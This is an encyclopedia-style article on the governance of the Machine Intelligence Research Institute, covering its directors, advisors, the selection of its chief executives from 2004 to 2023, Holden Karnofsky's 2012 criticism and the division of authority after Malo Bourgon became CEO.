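# The board of directors and internal governance of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

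## Who has sat on the board and who has advised it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US charity concerned with the danger of artificial intelligence smarter than people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and it took its current name in January 2013. For much of its history it worked on the mathematics of making such an AI safe. Its staff now also study regulation and international agreements, and try to persuade policymakers and the public that the danger is real. In its annual public tax return for 2024, *Form 990* (2025), MIRI reported 28 employees, $6.5 million of spending and $15.2 million of net assets. A board of five directors has final authority over the charity.

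### Directors, officers, chief executives and advisors

A charity has no owners, so its directors hold the legal authority that owners otherwise would, and they exercise it together by vote. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and senior pay, and have a legal duty to put the charity's stated purpose ahead of their own interests. Most boards meet a few times a year and leave daily management to the staff.

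MIRI is a Georgia corporation because it started out near Atlanta. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. The purpose its directors must serve has changed. From 2000 to 2006 MIRI, then called SIAI, told the tax authority that it existed to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Since 2013 its stated aim has been to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. The 2024 return repeats the 2013 wording, including a clause that allows MIRI to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

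An officer, such as the president, secretary or treasurer, may or may not be a director. In 2024 MIRI's secretary, Blake Borgeson, was also a director and was unpaid, while Jimmy Rintjema, the treasurer and chief financial officer, had no seat on the board. The chief executive runs the organisation and answers to the board, but need not be a director either. Malo Bourgon, chief executive since 2023, is not among the five directors listed on MIRI's *Team* page of May 2026.

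Titles are a poor guide to who sat on the board. Michael Anissimov became SIAI's "advocacy director" in 2004 and Ben Goertzel became its "director of research" in 2007, but both were staff positions without a board vote. "Executive director" is also a staff title, although the person who holds it may also sit on the board. The "president" was the chief executive when Michael Vassar held the title from 2009, but has not been since Bourgon became CEO.

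Two of the current directors, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are also full-time staff. The other three, Borgeson, Edwin Evans and Anna Salamon, are unpaid. For 2024, MIRI listed twelve people as working forty hours a week and three as averaging one hour. Evans is one of those three, and the other two are almost certainly Borgeson and Salamon. MIRI counts three of its five directors as independent, a term with a technical meaning in tax reporting.

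Advisors stand outside this structure. They lend counsel or reputation, they have no vote, and they do not carry a director's legal duties.

### The board by period

| Period | Directors on record | Chair | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2010 | Founders: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (dates of any board service unconfirmed). Ray Kurzweil, nominally, for some of 2007–2010 | Unknown | Fragmentary |
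| About 2011 | Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors, unnamed | Unknown | One informed comment |
| 2012–2013 | No full list | Unknown | Gap |
| 2014 | Evans, Matthew Fallshaw, Kevin Fischer, Vassar, Yudkowsky | Evans | Annual return |
| 2015–2017 | Evans, Fallshaw, Salamon, Yudkowsky; possibly Soares | Evans | Annual returns |
| 2018–2020 | Borgeson, Evans, Salamon, Yudkowsky; possibly Soares | Evans | Annual returns |
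| 2021–2022 | Borgeson, Evans, Salamon, Soares, Yudkowsky | Evans | Annual returns |
| 2023 to May 2026 | The same five | Yudkowsky | Annual returns to 2024, then the team page |

The table is reliable from 2014 onward but weak for earlier years. The older version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page links to returns for every year back to 2000. The easiest way to access them is *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity filings, but it names directors and officers only from 2014. For earlier years it gives totals or just the documents. A complete list for 2000 to 2013 would have to come from those documents, and secondary accounts fill only some of the gap.

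The returns appear to list anyone who held a post at any point in the year. The 2015 return, for example, lists two executive directors, Luke Muehlhauser and Soares, because Soares succeeded Muehlhauser that June. A person listed for a given year may therefore have left before December.

### The early board, 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporated SIAI on 27 July 2000, and its own later account lists the same three founders. By April 2001, as Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the tax authority had recognised SIAI as a public charity, and donors could deduct their gifts from tax.

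Founders of an organization this small usually sit on its board, but they don't always. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed the charity's returns as a prospective donor and found that SIAI had paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005, with a note that he was also an officer. It is unclear how long the Atkinses stayed in any governing role.

Sources disagree about how long Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, served on the board. A blog's copy of the Wikipedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011) calls him one of SIAI's directors. JoshuaFox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, a short history posted on the discussion site LessWrong, put him on the board "in varying capacities" until 2010. Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI by then, replied in the comments that he doubted Kurzweil had served for long and thought he had attended at most one board meeting. Fox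 explained that the dates 2007 to 2010 came from Wikipedia and from a vague memory of seeing Kurzweil's name on a list of board members in 2007.

Muehlhauser added that, as far as he could tell from the board's minutes, there had been a misunderstanding between Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson, the executive director until early 2009, and Kurzweil spent most of his time "on" the board without knowing he was a member. Muehlhauser had arrived only in 2011 and said he had no first-hand knowledge. His account still deserves more weight than the other two, because he was working from minutes and Fox was working largely from Wikipedia. Most likely, SIAI did list Kurzweil as a director and he did next to nothing in the role. If so, SIAI was advertising a famous director who was not helping to govern it, and an encyclopaedia repeated the mistake.

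By 2011 there had been "a major turnover" of the board, according to a commenter with some knowledge of the charity's controls. The commenter was answering questions from readers of Reinhart's post about a theft of $118,803 that SIAI reported for 2009. The board now consisted of three major recent donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky. The commenter said that it reviewed the charity's transactions at monthly meetings and that directors could look at the bank accounts online at any time. That is close supervision by the standards of most charity boards.

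The commenter did not name the three donors. Evans is a plausible candidate, but no source confirms that he was one of them. He and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, matched other people's gifts to SIAI up to $125,000 over the winter of 2010 to 2011, and Evans was chairman by 2014.

### The board since 2014

ProPublica's data for 2014 show Evans as chairman, Fischer as director and treasurer, Yudkowsky as director and secretary, and Fallshaw and Vassar as directors. Vassar was still a director although he had left the staff in 2012 to start MetaMed, a medical advice company.

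The 2015 return no longer lists Fischer or Vassar, and it adds Salamon. The returns don't establish whether Soares also joined the board that year, when he became executive director in June. From 2015 to 2020 they list him only as "Executive Director", while they list Yudkowsky as "Director/Secretary". Soares first appears as "Director/President" in the 2021 return. He may have had a vote before then, and it is similarly unclear whether Muehlhauser had one in 2014.

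The 2018 return lists Borgeson in place of Fallshaw, and nobody left the board between then and May 2026. Across those twelve years, three directors left (Fischer, Vassar and Fallshaw) and three joined (Salamon, Borgeson and Soares). Evans and Yudkowsky served throughout.

The board had five members in both 2011 and 2024, while annual spending rose roughly tenfold, from about $645,000 in 2010 to $6.5 million. Net assets jumped to $29.6 million in 2021, when two cryptocurrency donors together gave about $20 million, but had fallen by nearly half by the end of 2024 because MIRI was spending far more than it took in. Boards typically oversee how fast a charity spends its reserves, and MIRI had five people to do this, three of them giving perhaps an hour a week.

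The corporate offices have changed hands more often than the board seats. Fischer, the treasurer in 2014, was a director. Bourgon, then chief operating officer, was treasurer from 2016 to 2022, and Rintjema took over in 2023, so a staff member has held the office for about a decade. Yudkowsky, also a staff member, was secretary until 2022. In 2023 he replaced Evans as chair, and Borgeson, who is not on the payroll, became secretary.

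### The three outside directors

Edwin Evans, a cofounder of Linc Global, has been a director since at least 2014 and chairman for most of that time. In JoshuaFox's comment thread, Muehlhauser named him among the people who had found SIAI through its writings on AI rather than its later writings on rationality. MIRI lists him among its largest donors, each of whom has given at least $500,000.

Anna Salamon is a former member of staff. In 2009 she was a research fellow at SIAI, working on how to forecast the arrival of advanced AI. That year she gave an invited talk on the subject at a Santa Fe Institute conference, spoke twice at the Singularity Summit (SIAI's annual conference), and co-wrote a paper that proposed replacing stories about the future of AI with probability distributions. In February 2011 she was a full-time employee on $36,000 a year, according to notes of a conversation with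 SIAI by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). She counts as an outside director only because MIRI no longer employs her. Her inside knowledge of the organization helps her oversee it in some ways and hinders her in others.

Blake Borgeson has been a director since 2018 and secretary since 2023. His best-documented work for MIRI was on where the organization should be located.

In October 2020 Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, announced on Facebook that the institute was thinking of leaving Berkeley. It was seriously considering two places, the northeastern United States (New Hampshire in particular) and the area around Toronto. Bensinger said he could not yet give the reasons, but was announcing the possibility early so that people could take it into account in their own plans, such as moving to the Bay Area to be near MIRI. That December Bourgon reported that moving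 staff during the pandemic had gone fairly well, and discussed what this might imply for a permanent move. Bensinger posted another update in May 2021.

By 1 July 2021, Borgeson had said that MIRI would stay where it was for the time being, because it was too unsure of its long-term strategy to commit to a new place, and that it would be more flexible about remote work. Timelines describes him as the board member whom MIRI had "tasked with leading/coordinating" the decision process.

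A board can reasonably decide whether to relocate an organisation, but coordinating the process is more often a job for management, and MIRI had both an executive director and a chief operating officer at the time. There are still sensible reasons to give the job to an unpaid director, whose home and commute do not depend on the outcome as employees' do, and doing so leaves senior staff free for other work. However, a director who runs a project is badly placed to judge afterwards how well it went, which matters more on a board of only five. It is not clear who gave Borgeson the task, or whether the directors took a formal vote at the end. For at least this one large decision, MIRI did not strictly separate governance from management.

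### The advisors

By early 2006, SIAI had a Board of Advisors, which had no authority over the charity. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel joined it on 13 February 2006, six days before the end of a fundraiser in which he matched donations up to $100,000. According to the blog's copy of *Singularity Institute*, a weak source that nothing contradicts, the members by 2011 included Thiel, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Nanotech Institute.

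Little is recorded about what these people did as advisors. Timelines logs events as small as a change of web address, but it has no entry for a meeting of the advisors or for any recommendation they made. Reinhart found a gift of $125,000 from Thiel in 2007, and credits him and Kurzweil with helping SIAI to start the Singularity Summit in 2006, but Thiel could have done all of this as a patron, without the title of advisor. The title may also have been used loosely. One commenter under Reinhart's post recalled that SIAI's blog had once called Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, a "scientific advisor".

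After the institute changed its name to MIRI, Bostrom was a research advisor to it but never an employee. Their only recorded collaboration from that time is his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to bring the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. MIRI contributed substantially to its publication.

An older version of the staff page, MIRI's *Our Team*, dates from after Bourgon became chief executive in 2023 and has a short section headed "Spotlighted Advisors". It names four people:

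- Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute
- Steve Omohundro, president of Self-Aware Systems
- Christine Peterson, who had by then been an advisor for at least a dozen years
- Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, whose third edition, in 2009, cited Yudkowsky

Bostrom is not listed, but "Spotlighted" suggests a selection from a longer list, so his absence doesn't prove that he had stopped advising. The page gives the advisors' names and affiliations but no duties, which fits the idea that their standing in the field was a large part of what they offered.

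By May 2026, MIRI's page had headings for leadership, staff and board but no longer had one for advisors. MIRI may have let the arrangement lapse, or it may just have stopped publicising it. The annual returns don't show which, because Form 990 requires a charity to list its directors, officers and best-paid staff, but not unpaid advisors.

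## How the chief executives were chosen, 2004 to 2015

Four people ran the institute in turn between 2004 and 2015: Tyler Emerson, Michael Vassar, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares. There is no sign that the institute ever advertised the job. Most of the evidence about how they got the job comes from their own announcements and a 2012 argument on LessWrong, and none of it describes the board's deliberations.

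### Tyler Emerson, 2004

On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, that SIAI needed an executive director. According to Timelines, he also said that it needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. The message, which went to a small group of enthusiasts, is the closest thing to a public call for candidates before any of the four appointments.

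SIAI announced Emerson's appointment ten months later, on 4 March 2004. He had helped organise the first Accelerating Change Conference, a futurist meeting at Stanford, and became SIAI's second full-time employee, according to a blog's copy of the charity's Wikipedia article, *Yudkowsky* (2005). There is no public account of the decision to appoint him, but the founders presumably made it, since there was hardly anyone else who could.

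Emerson (2004) wrote in *The SIAI Voice*, the charity's first bulletin, that he would concentrate on fundraising, marketing and planning, and try to build a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. At the time, SIAI's regular donors gave a total of $280 a month, and it was looking for donors to put up $10,000 in matching funds so that it could pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. Of the roughly $9,000 that the bulletin lists for March and April, $7,000 came from Edwin Evans, who later chaired the board.

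Emerson did well relative to that starting point. SIAI set up its advisory board in October 2004, with Bostrom and Peterson as the first members, and over the next two years it moved to the Bay Area, won Thiel's support and started the Singularity Summit. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006), a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, called the change from a "force-of-will personal venture" to a professional advocacy group "quite impressive". Emerson left in early 2009 for reasons that are not public.

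### Michael Vassar, 2009

Vassar's appointment is the least documented of the four. In *Introducing Myself*, posted on the institute's website on 16 February 2009, he announced that he was its president and had been taking over the management "over the last few weeks". He said donors and volunteers should now write to him instead of Emerson. He did not say who had chosen him or whether there had been other candidates.

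He did set out his qualifications. He had supported SIAI since its founding and had played a major part in arranging the matching funds for its 2007 fundraiser. He had an MBA and was leaving an online music licensing firm he had founded. So he came from among the people who already gave SIAI money and help, rather than from its staff.

His plans were mostly about research. He wanted to publish more, recruit research fellows, give grants to promising academics elsewhere, and ask experts when they expected advanced AI to arrive. He also meant to finish software that exposed inconsistencies in people's forecasts. SIAI put what seems to be the same tool online that autumn as *The Uncertain Future*. The Summit would continue. He announced no plans for the charity's administration, which turned out to be its weakest point.

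In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, uncovered the theft that SIAI reported for that year. SIAI hired her as chief compliance officer in December and made her chief operating officer in April 2010. In a comment under Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser credited her with building "a 'real' Board and officers" and starting monthly board meetings in February 2010.

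If SIAI had no "real" board until a year after Vassar took over, the directors probably did not formally choose either him or Emerson. More likely, Yudkowsky and a few others agreed on someone. In the same comments, Yudkowsky described his early chief executives as "people who I hoped would be able to run the organization", which fits with his having had a large say.

Vassar seems to have been turning to other projects well before he gave up the job. In February 2011 SIAI told GiveWell that his idea for a "Persistent Problems Group" needed funding and might or might not operate under SIAI. The group would have gathered experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. By the end of the year he was starting his medical company. He offered to stop taking a salary but kept the title of president, because he would go on making contacts for SIAI and spreading its ideas.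 He also kept his seat on the board.

### Luke Muehlhauser, 2011

Muehlhauser described how he got the job in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), recorded soon after his appointment. In March 2011, while still an outsider, he complained that SIAI published too little in academic journals and wrote a LessWrong post explaining how it could do better. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he wasn't good enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until Louie Helm, a volunteer, persuaded him over Skype to apply. He became an intern in April, a paid researcher in September and executive director in November.

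As an intern, Muehlhauser spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone at SIAI on its first strategic plan, which the board ratified and SIAI published. A commenter with inside knowledge put the time spent on several earlier attempts at between 400 and 1,800 hours, and recalled that people had given up each time because the document was taking too long to finish. Muehlhauser's plan committed SIAI to moving most of its rationality training into a separate organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012, so that SIAI could concentrate on AI.

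The plan also let the directors see how he worked with the whole organisation. They probably did not intend it as a test, since Yudkowsky wrote that SIAI had paid Muehlhauser to stay on "well before we knew he would become Executive Director".

Muehlhauser recalled in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) that the board asked him to take the job and that he was reluctant because it meant leaving research. At the time he said only that SIAI needed somebody to run it and that he was "the favorite choice", which implies some comparison with other people, though he didn't name any. The board then consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three donors, so Vassar may well have helped to choose his own successor.

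One reader asked whether it would look bad to have a chief executive who had recently been an intern. Muehlhauser replied that SIAI put competent, hard-working people who were committed to its aims where they could do the most good, however long they had been there. He admitted that the research team "took a hit" when he left it. He later added that he had no management experience, and that he read what experts advised, talked to people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. When he phoned SIAI's advisors after his appointment, most said that nobody at SIAI had ever asked for their advice.

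### Karnofsky's criticism and the reply

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which people had repeatedly asked to evaluate SIAI. On 11 May 2012, six months after Muehlhauser took over, he published a post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend SIAI. He spent much of the post disputing SIAI's arguments about AI, and the rest explaining why he thought SIAI was not competent enough to be worth supporting.

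Karnofsky found few outside achievements by which to judge SIAI. The strategic plan and the new monthly reports made it more transparent, but they contained almost no targets it could clearly miss, apart from basic ones such as designing a new website. Staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of making it safe. He also thought that SIAI's people believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than others, and that this made them too selective about whom they hired and whose criticism they took seriously. He regarded the theft as a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both.

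He called the new management, Muehlhauser and Helm (by then director of development), "a step forward" in transparency and willingness to test themselves, but said they were too new for him to judge.

Muehlhauser had read a draft, and he agreed with much of it, especially about "past organizational competence". Under the post he listed what had changed since September 2011, when he and Helm joined the staff. The changes that matter most for governance were these:

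| | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | None | One approved by the board |
| Supervision | Very little direct management | Regular meetings with each member of staff |
| Work logs | None | Staff logs go to Muehlhauser; his own goes to all staff and the board |
| Project costs | Almost no detailed tracking | Spreadsheets, with a summary for the board |
| Bookkeeping | Accountant's advice ignored | Working with the accountant on best practice |
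| Bank accounts | Too little monitoring to catch the theft early | Consolidated, with three or four people checking them |

This is a chief executive's account of his own first months, so it should be read with some caution. But he was frank about how bad things had been, and claimed only that SIAI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". He also acknowledged that Willey had begun some of the work under Vassar. Several of the changes gave the directors information they had lacked.

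Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky then disagreed in public about why the improvements had taken eleven years. Yudkowsky argued that they required more money than SIAI had in earlier years. Muehlhauser answered that many of them cost very little. His list of open research problems had taken 16 hours to write, and the basics, such as a donor database and proper bookkeeping, came straight out of a *Nonprofits for Dummies* book. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had read such a book in 2000, when he was founding SIAI. If so, SIAI had access to the advice from the start but lacked someone to carry it out.

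Yudkowsky gave a similar account in his clarification. He wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, that the people he had hoped would run it "didn't succeed in doing so either", and that money had kept SIAI going until it found Muehlhauser. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (July 2012), he added that he had never claimed any talent for management and so had kept trying to hand the job to others.

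There is little evidence of what the directors thought of this. Karnofsky had offered to consider up to 50,000 words of reply if either the executive director or a majority of the board endorsed them. Muehlhauser endorsed about 14,000 words as executive director. When a reader expressed surprise that he could be so blunt in public, he replied that nobody had fired, reprimanded or even questioned him at the latest board meeting.

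### Nate Soares, 2015

On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving to do research at GiveWell, which had declined to recommend SIAI three years earlier. He gave his "passion for doing research" as the reason, which is consistent with his reluctance in 2011. Soares would take over on 1 June.

Soares had gone to his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. In a little over a year as a researcher he wrote or co-wrote a dozen papers, six of them for MIRI's technical agenda, its statement of the research problems it thought most important. Soares noted in *Introductions* (2015) that he had run a robotics team and two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but that heading MIRI was his first professional leadership role.

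This time MIRI gave reasons for its choice. Muehlhauser called Soares "our top choice" and praised his commitment, technical ability, work ethic, communication, strategic thinking and ability to pick up new skills quickly. As before, the wording implies that there were other candidates, but nobody named them.

Muehlhauser also wrote that Soares had "unanimous support from myself and the rest of the Board". Read literally, this means that Muehlhauser was a director and had a vote on his own successor. The annual returns do not settle whether he was a director, and the wording may have been loose, since in the *June 2015 Newsletter* he wrote only of unanimous support "from the Board". If it was accurate, the executive director may have had a seat on the board by custom, and Soares may have had one from the start of his tenure.

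The handover from Muehlhauser to Soares was the most orderly of the four. It took almost four weeks from the announcement, during which they talked at length about running the institute, and Muehlhauser stayed on as an informal advisor. Soares inherited day-to-day operations that Muehlhauser and the management team had spent about a year tightening. He did not promise to reform the institute, which Muehlhauser had needed to do. One of his top priorities was to hire more researchers, and he had already recruited one, Jessica Taylor, to start in August.

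### Insiders and open searches

Nothing suggests that the institute held an open search for any of these appointments. In 2015 it publicly invited people with "significant executive experience" to apply, but it did so in the same post that announced Soares's appointment.

It isn't clear that SIAI was looking for managers even among its own recruits. One commenter in 2012 said that the visiting fellows programme, which brought promising people to SIAI for short stays, was partly meant to find replacements for the existing management. Another, who had offered to help run SIAI at the time, had never heard of this. He recalled that the programme scored fellows on conference papers and popularity on LessWrong, and gave no points for administrative work beyond cleaning the house and giving people lifts. The second account is more convincing because it is so specific. It also supports John Maxwell's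 comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that SIAI had "stumbled across" Muehlhauser and Helm.

There were still good reasons to promote insiders. The directors had watched Muehlhauser work for about seven months and Soares for more than a year, which told them far more than interviews with strangers would have. SIAI was spending about $500,000 a year in 2011, so a professional search would have been a serious expense. Few experienced managers took the danger from AI seriously enough to want the job, and an outsider who didn't take it seriously might have steered the charity towards more conventional work.

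The main drawback was a narrow pool of candidates. SIAI attracted people who liked thinking and writing about AI, and had to hope that one of them could manage an organization. Promoting researchers left them doing less research. Choosing people who already shared its outlook also did not address Karnofsky's concern that SIAI listened too little to those who didn't.

The insiders did better, though by less than it first appears. Emerson and Vassar had more relevant backgrounds on paper, but they are almost certainly the people Yudkowsky said had not succeeded. Timelines notes that Muehlhauser has received credit for turning the institute around. But he started with advantages they had lacked, including a board that met every month and a capable chief operating officer. He also had more money, much of it from support that began under Emerson. Thiel, who became a donor in that period, provided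 $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 SIAI raised in the year before its conversation with GiveWell.

By 2015, MIRI had less reason to skip a search. It was better known and better run, and it could have advertised the vacancy on its own blog for free. The directors might still have chosen Soares after a search, but they would have been able to compare him with outside candidates.

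## The 2023 change of leadership and the division of authority

In 2023 MIRI again promoted from within, making Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, chief executive in place of Nate Soares, who had held the job since 2015. Soares became president and kept his seat on the board, and Yudkowsky became the board's chair. Bourgon therefore answers to a board that includes two of his senior colleagues.

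### Bourgon's earlier career

Bourgon joined the institute in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph. By 2023 only Yudkowsky had been there longer. Bourgon coordinated the first research workshops, set up the process for hiring researchers from overseas, and planned MIRI's part in a 24-hour online fundraiser in 2014, which brought in $171,575 in donations and prizes. Soares made him chief operating officer in 2016.

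When MIRI announced that promotion, Soares called Bourgon "our secret weapon". He wrote that Muehlhauser had provided the vision and planning that made MIRI a mature research organisation, while Bourgon had largely carried them out. Bourgon can't have contributed much to the repairs that Muehlhauser listed in May 2012, because he had only just arrived. But by 2016 he had put together nearly every system and piece of software MIRI used, some of them with Alex Vermeer, a friend from Guelph.

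In 2016, as "second-in-command", Bourgon took charge of finances, events, internal systems and the operations team, which gave Soares more time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research. Their titles in 2023 reflected much the same division of work.

### The handover

Bourgon became CEO on a trial basis in February 2023, and MIRI made the change official in June. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (MIRI, 2023), a post by its new communications manager, Gretta Duleba, made the news public in October and acknowledged that it was "somewhat overdue". Bourgon published a new strategy on 4 January 2024.

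There is no sign that the institute had tried out a chief executive before. The trial gave the directors four months to watch Bourgon use his new authority while they could still easily reverse the decision. Because the announcement came so late, donors had no public notice for eight months of who was running the charity. MIRI did not say whether the board considered anyone else or how it voted. Soares was a director, so he could have voted on his own successor.

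Six people changed roles:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer and treasurer | Chief executive officer |
| Nate Soares | Executive director, with a board seat | President, with a board seat |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior research fellow, director and secretary | Senior research fellow and chair of the board |
| Edwin Evans | Chair of the board | Director |
| Alex Vermeer | Already running the operations team | Chief operating officer |
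| Jimmy Rintjema | Already handling much of HR and finance | Chief financial officer and treasurer |

The most significant move for governance was the swap between Yudkowsky and Evans. The board's membership stayed the same, but its leadership passed from an unpaid outsider to a staff member.

### The reasons MIRI gave

MIRI presented much of this as matching titles to how the organisation already worked. Bourgon had handled much of its daily operations for years while Soares concentrated on strategy and research. MIRI wrote that it made Yudkowsky chair to reflect "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its strategic direction.

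Soares likewise called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". He praised Bourgon's record, including buying and running a rural residence for staff who wanted to avoid cities during the pandemic. But he wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. Public awareness of AI had since opened new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them.

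The change went further than "status quo" suggests. MIRI wrote that Bourgon was taking on "a lot more decision-making authority" and more responsibility for steering the organisation. There was also a trial, which would hardly have been needed just to correct job titles.

Morale was low because the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", as Soares wrote in December 2020, and MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for another plan. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 as it scaled back.

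One reader of the announcement asked why low morale would be a reason to keep the status quo. Bourgon replied that most people at MIRI were pessimistic about humanity's chances and had become more so. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had once thought most promising, and had found nothing to replace it. Both showed their despair openly, which Bourgon thought had been "rough" for the organisation because they were its chief executive and its founder.

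Bourgon also clarified what Soares had meant, saying that as chief operating officer he had gradually taken on work normally done by the head of an organisation, but that Soares was "definitely still the one in charge" and had a large influence on MIRI's culture. Bourgon considered himself better suited to some parts of managing and leading people, and hoped to "rally the troops" in a way that Soares had not managed.

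The reader was not satisfied and asked why MIRI would think open despair worked better than good morale. Another commenter answered that the two men's despair reflected what they really believed. Both points can be right, because MIRI could not ask its leaders to fake optimism but could put someone else in charge of the staff. Bourgon's answer is unusually candid for a new chief executive writing about a predecessor who still sits on his board. It also makes the change look more like a remedy for a problem than the official announcement does.

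There is little public evidence about whether morale recovered, but there is more about the political opportunities. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that a bipartisan group of senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on AI risk in December 2023. Stewart considered Bourgon's written statement the best current account of MIRI's policy recommendations. Two years later, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify.

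### Why Bourgon is not "executive director"

The chief executive of a US charity usually has the title "executive director". In a footnote to its announcement, MIRI explained that it prefers to use "director" in a title only for members of the board of directors. Soares was a board member when he held the title, but Bourgon is not on the board, so his title is "CEO".

The rule did not exist in the organisation's early years, when its "advocacy director" and "director of research" had no board seats, so it doesn't prove that every earlier executive director had a vote. According to the footnote, Soares was on the board "during his tenure" as chief executive. The footnote doesn't give the date he joined, but it is the best evidence that he had a seat before 2021, when the tax returns first list him as a director.

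The returns for 2021 and 2022 already list Soares as "Director/President", although he was still executive director in both years. The 2022 return may reflect his new title, since charities often file many months after the year ends. But the 2021 return was due by November 2022, before the trial began, so late filing doesn't explain it. In that return, "president" most likely meant the corporation's top officer, whatever title he used at work.

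The title "president" now means something different. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 names Bourgon as the principal officer but still lists Soares as president. Dating the handover from the word "president" in the returns would place it about two years too early.

### The three research budgets

Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical research was most promising. To balance their views, the board gave each of them a budget to fund research he chose, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organization. MIRI did not publish the amounts or any rules for spending them.

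The arrangement suited an organisation that had run out of research it was confident in, because each of the three could try ideas without the others' agreement and none could deny the others funding. It also limited the new chief executive's control. In most charities the chief executive divides the research money within a total that the board approves, but here the board had set some aside for two of his colleagues. Both were directors, so they sat on the board that set their own budgets.

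It is unclear how long the budgets lasted. In October 2023 MIRI wrote that the board "currently" provided them, but neither the January strategy nor the April newsletter mentions them. In the strategy, MIRI promised to keep investing in a "portfolio of research", which could have included the three budgets or replaced them.

According to a footnote to the strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. As two of the three budget holders, they therefore had little reason to fund the kind of research MIRI was known for, though they could have spent the money on something else.

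There was also less research money to divide. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* puts research spending at $1.76 million in 2025, down from $3.25 million the year before, while outreach rose from $1.76 million to $3.80 million. Pay, benefits and payroll taxes took up about $1.5 million of the research total, leaving roughly $250,000 for everything else. Grants to others fell from $119,058 to nothing. These figures don't prove that the budgets ended, because the budgets could have paid for staff time, but any that survived into 2025 were probably small.

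### A hypothetical disagreement

No public record shows how MIRI has settled a serious dispute between its chief executive and its chair, so this example is invented. Suppose Yudkowsky wants to spend $400,000 on a research project, and Bourgon would rather spend it on policy work.

Bourgon would ordinarily make the decision, because he runs the organisation and Yudkowsky is one of its employees. If Yudkowsky still had a large enough research budget of his own, he could pay for the project without persuading Bourgon. Otherwise he could take the matter to the board.

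Assuming the board decides by simple majority, Yudkowsky would need three of its five votes. If Soares agreed with him, he would still need one of the three outside directors, Borgeson, Evans or Salamon. If all three sided with Bourgon, who has no vote, they could outvote the two staff members. A chair does not normally get an extra vote, but usually sets the agenda and runs the meeting. Yudkowsky could therefore make sure the board discussed his project, and would have some influence over the discussion. If he abstained and the other four split evenly, the proposal would fail and Bourgon's decision would stand.

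Yudkowsky and Bourgon would probably settle a disagreement before any board vote. Bourgon might give way on a project he thought was a mistake, because he would know that the board can dismiss him and that he was opposing its chair. Or Yudkowsky, who has never claimed to be a manager, might defer to Bourgon.

The arrangement has benefits. Yudkowsky's ideas had shaped MIRI since its founding and would have carried weight whatever his title, so his appointment as chair at least made that influence clear to donors and staff. He and Soares can write and speak in public without running an office, and the directors hear their views on strategy first-hand.

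The main risk is that nobody can easily say no to Yudkowsky. Bourgon, the chief executive, manages Yudkowsky, who chairs the board that judges Bourgon's performance, and staff who disagree with Bourgon may be tempted to go to Yudkowsky instead. Soares's position adds to the difficulty, since MIRI gave him a "central role" in setting its vision and strategy while making Bourgon more responsible for steering the organization. The outside directors are the main check, but they have little time for oversight and must get much of their information from the people they supervise.

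As a simple safeguard, an outside director could lead the board's reviews of Bourgon's work and chair any discussion of a dispute between him and Yudkowsky. Evans, as the previous chair, would be an obvious choice. It is not clear whether MIRI does anything like this.

### Changes since 2023

The five people at the top in late 2023 were still there in May 2026, with much the same titles, though the level below them had changed more. The 2024 return adds "Deputy Chief Executive" to Vermeer's title, which makes him Bourgon's second-in-command, a role Bourgon once held under Soares.

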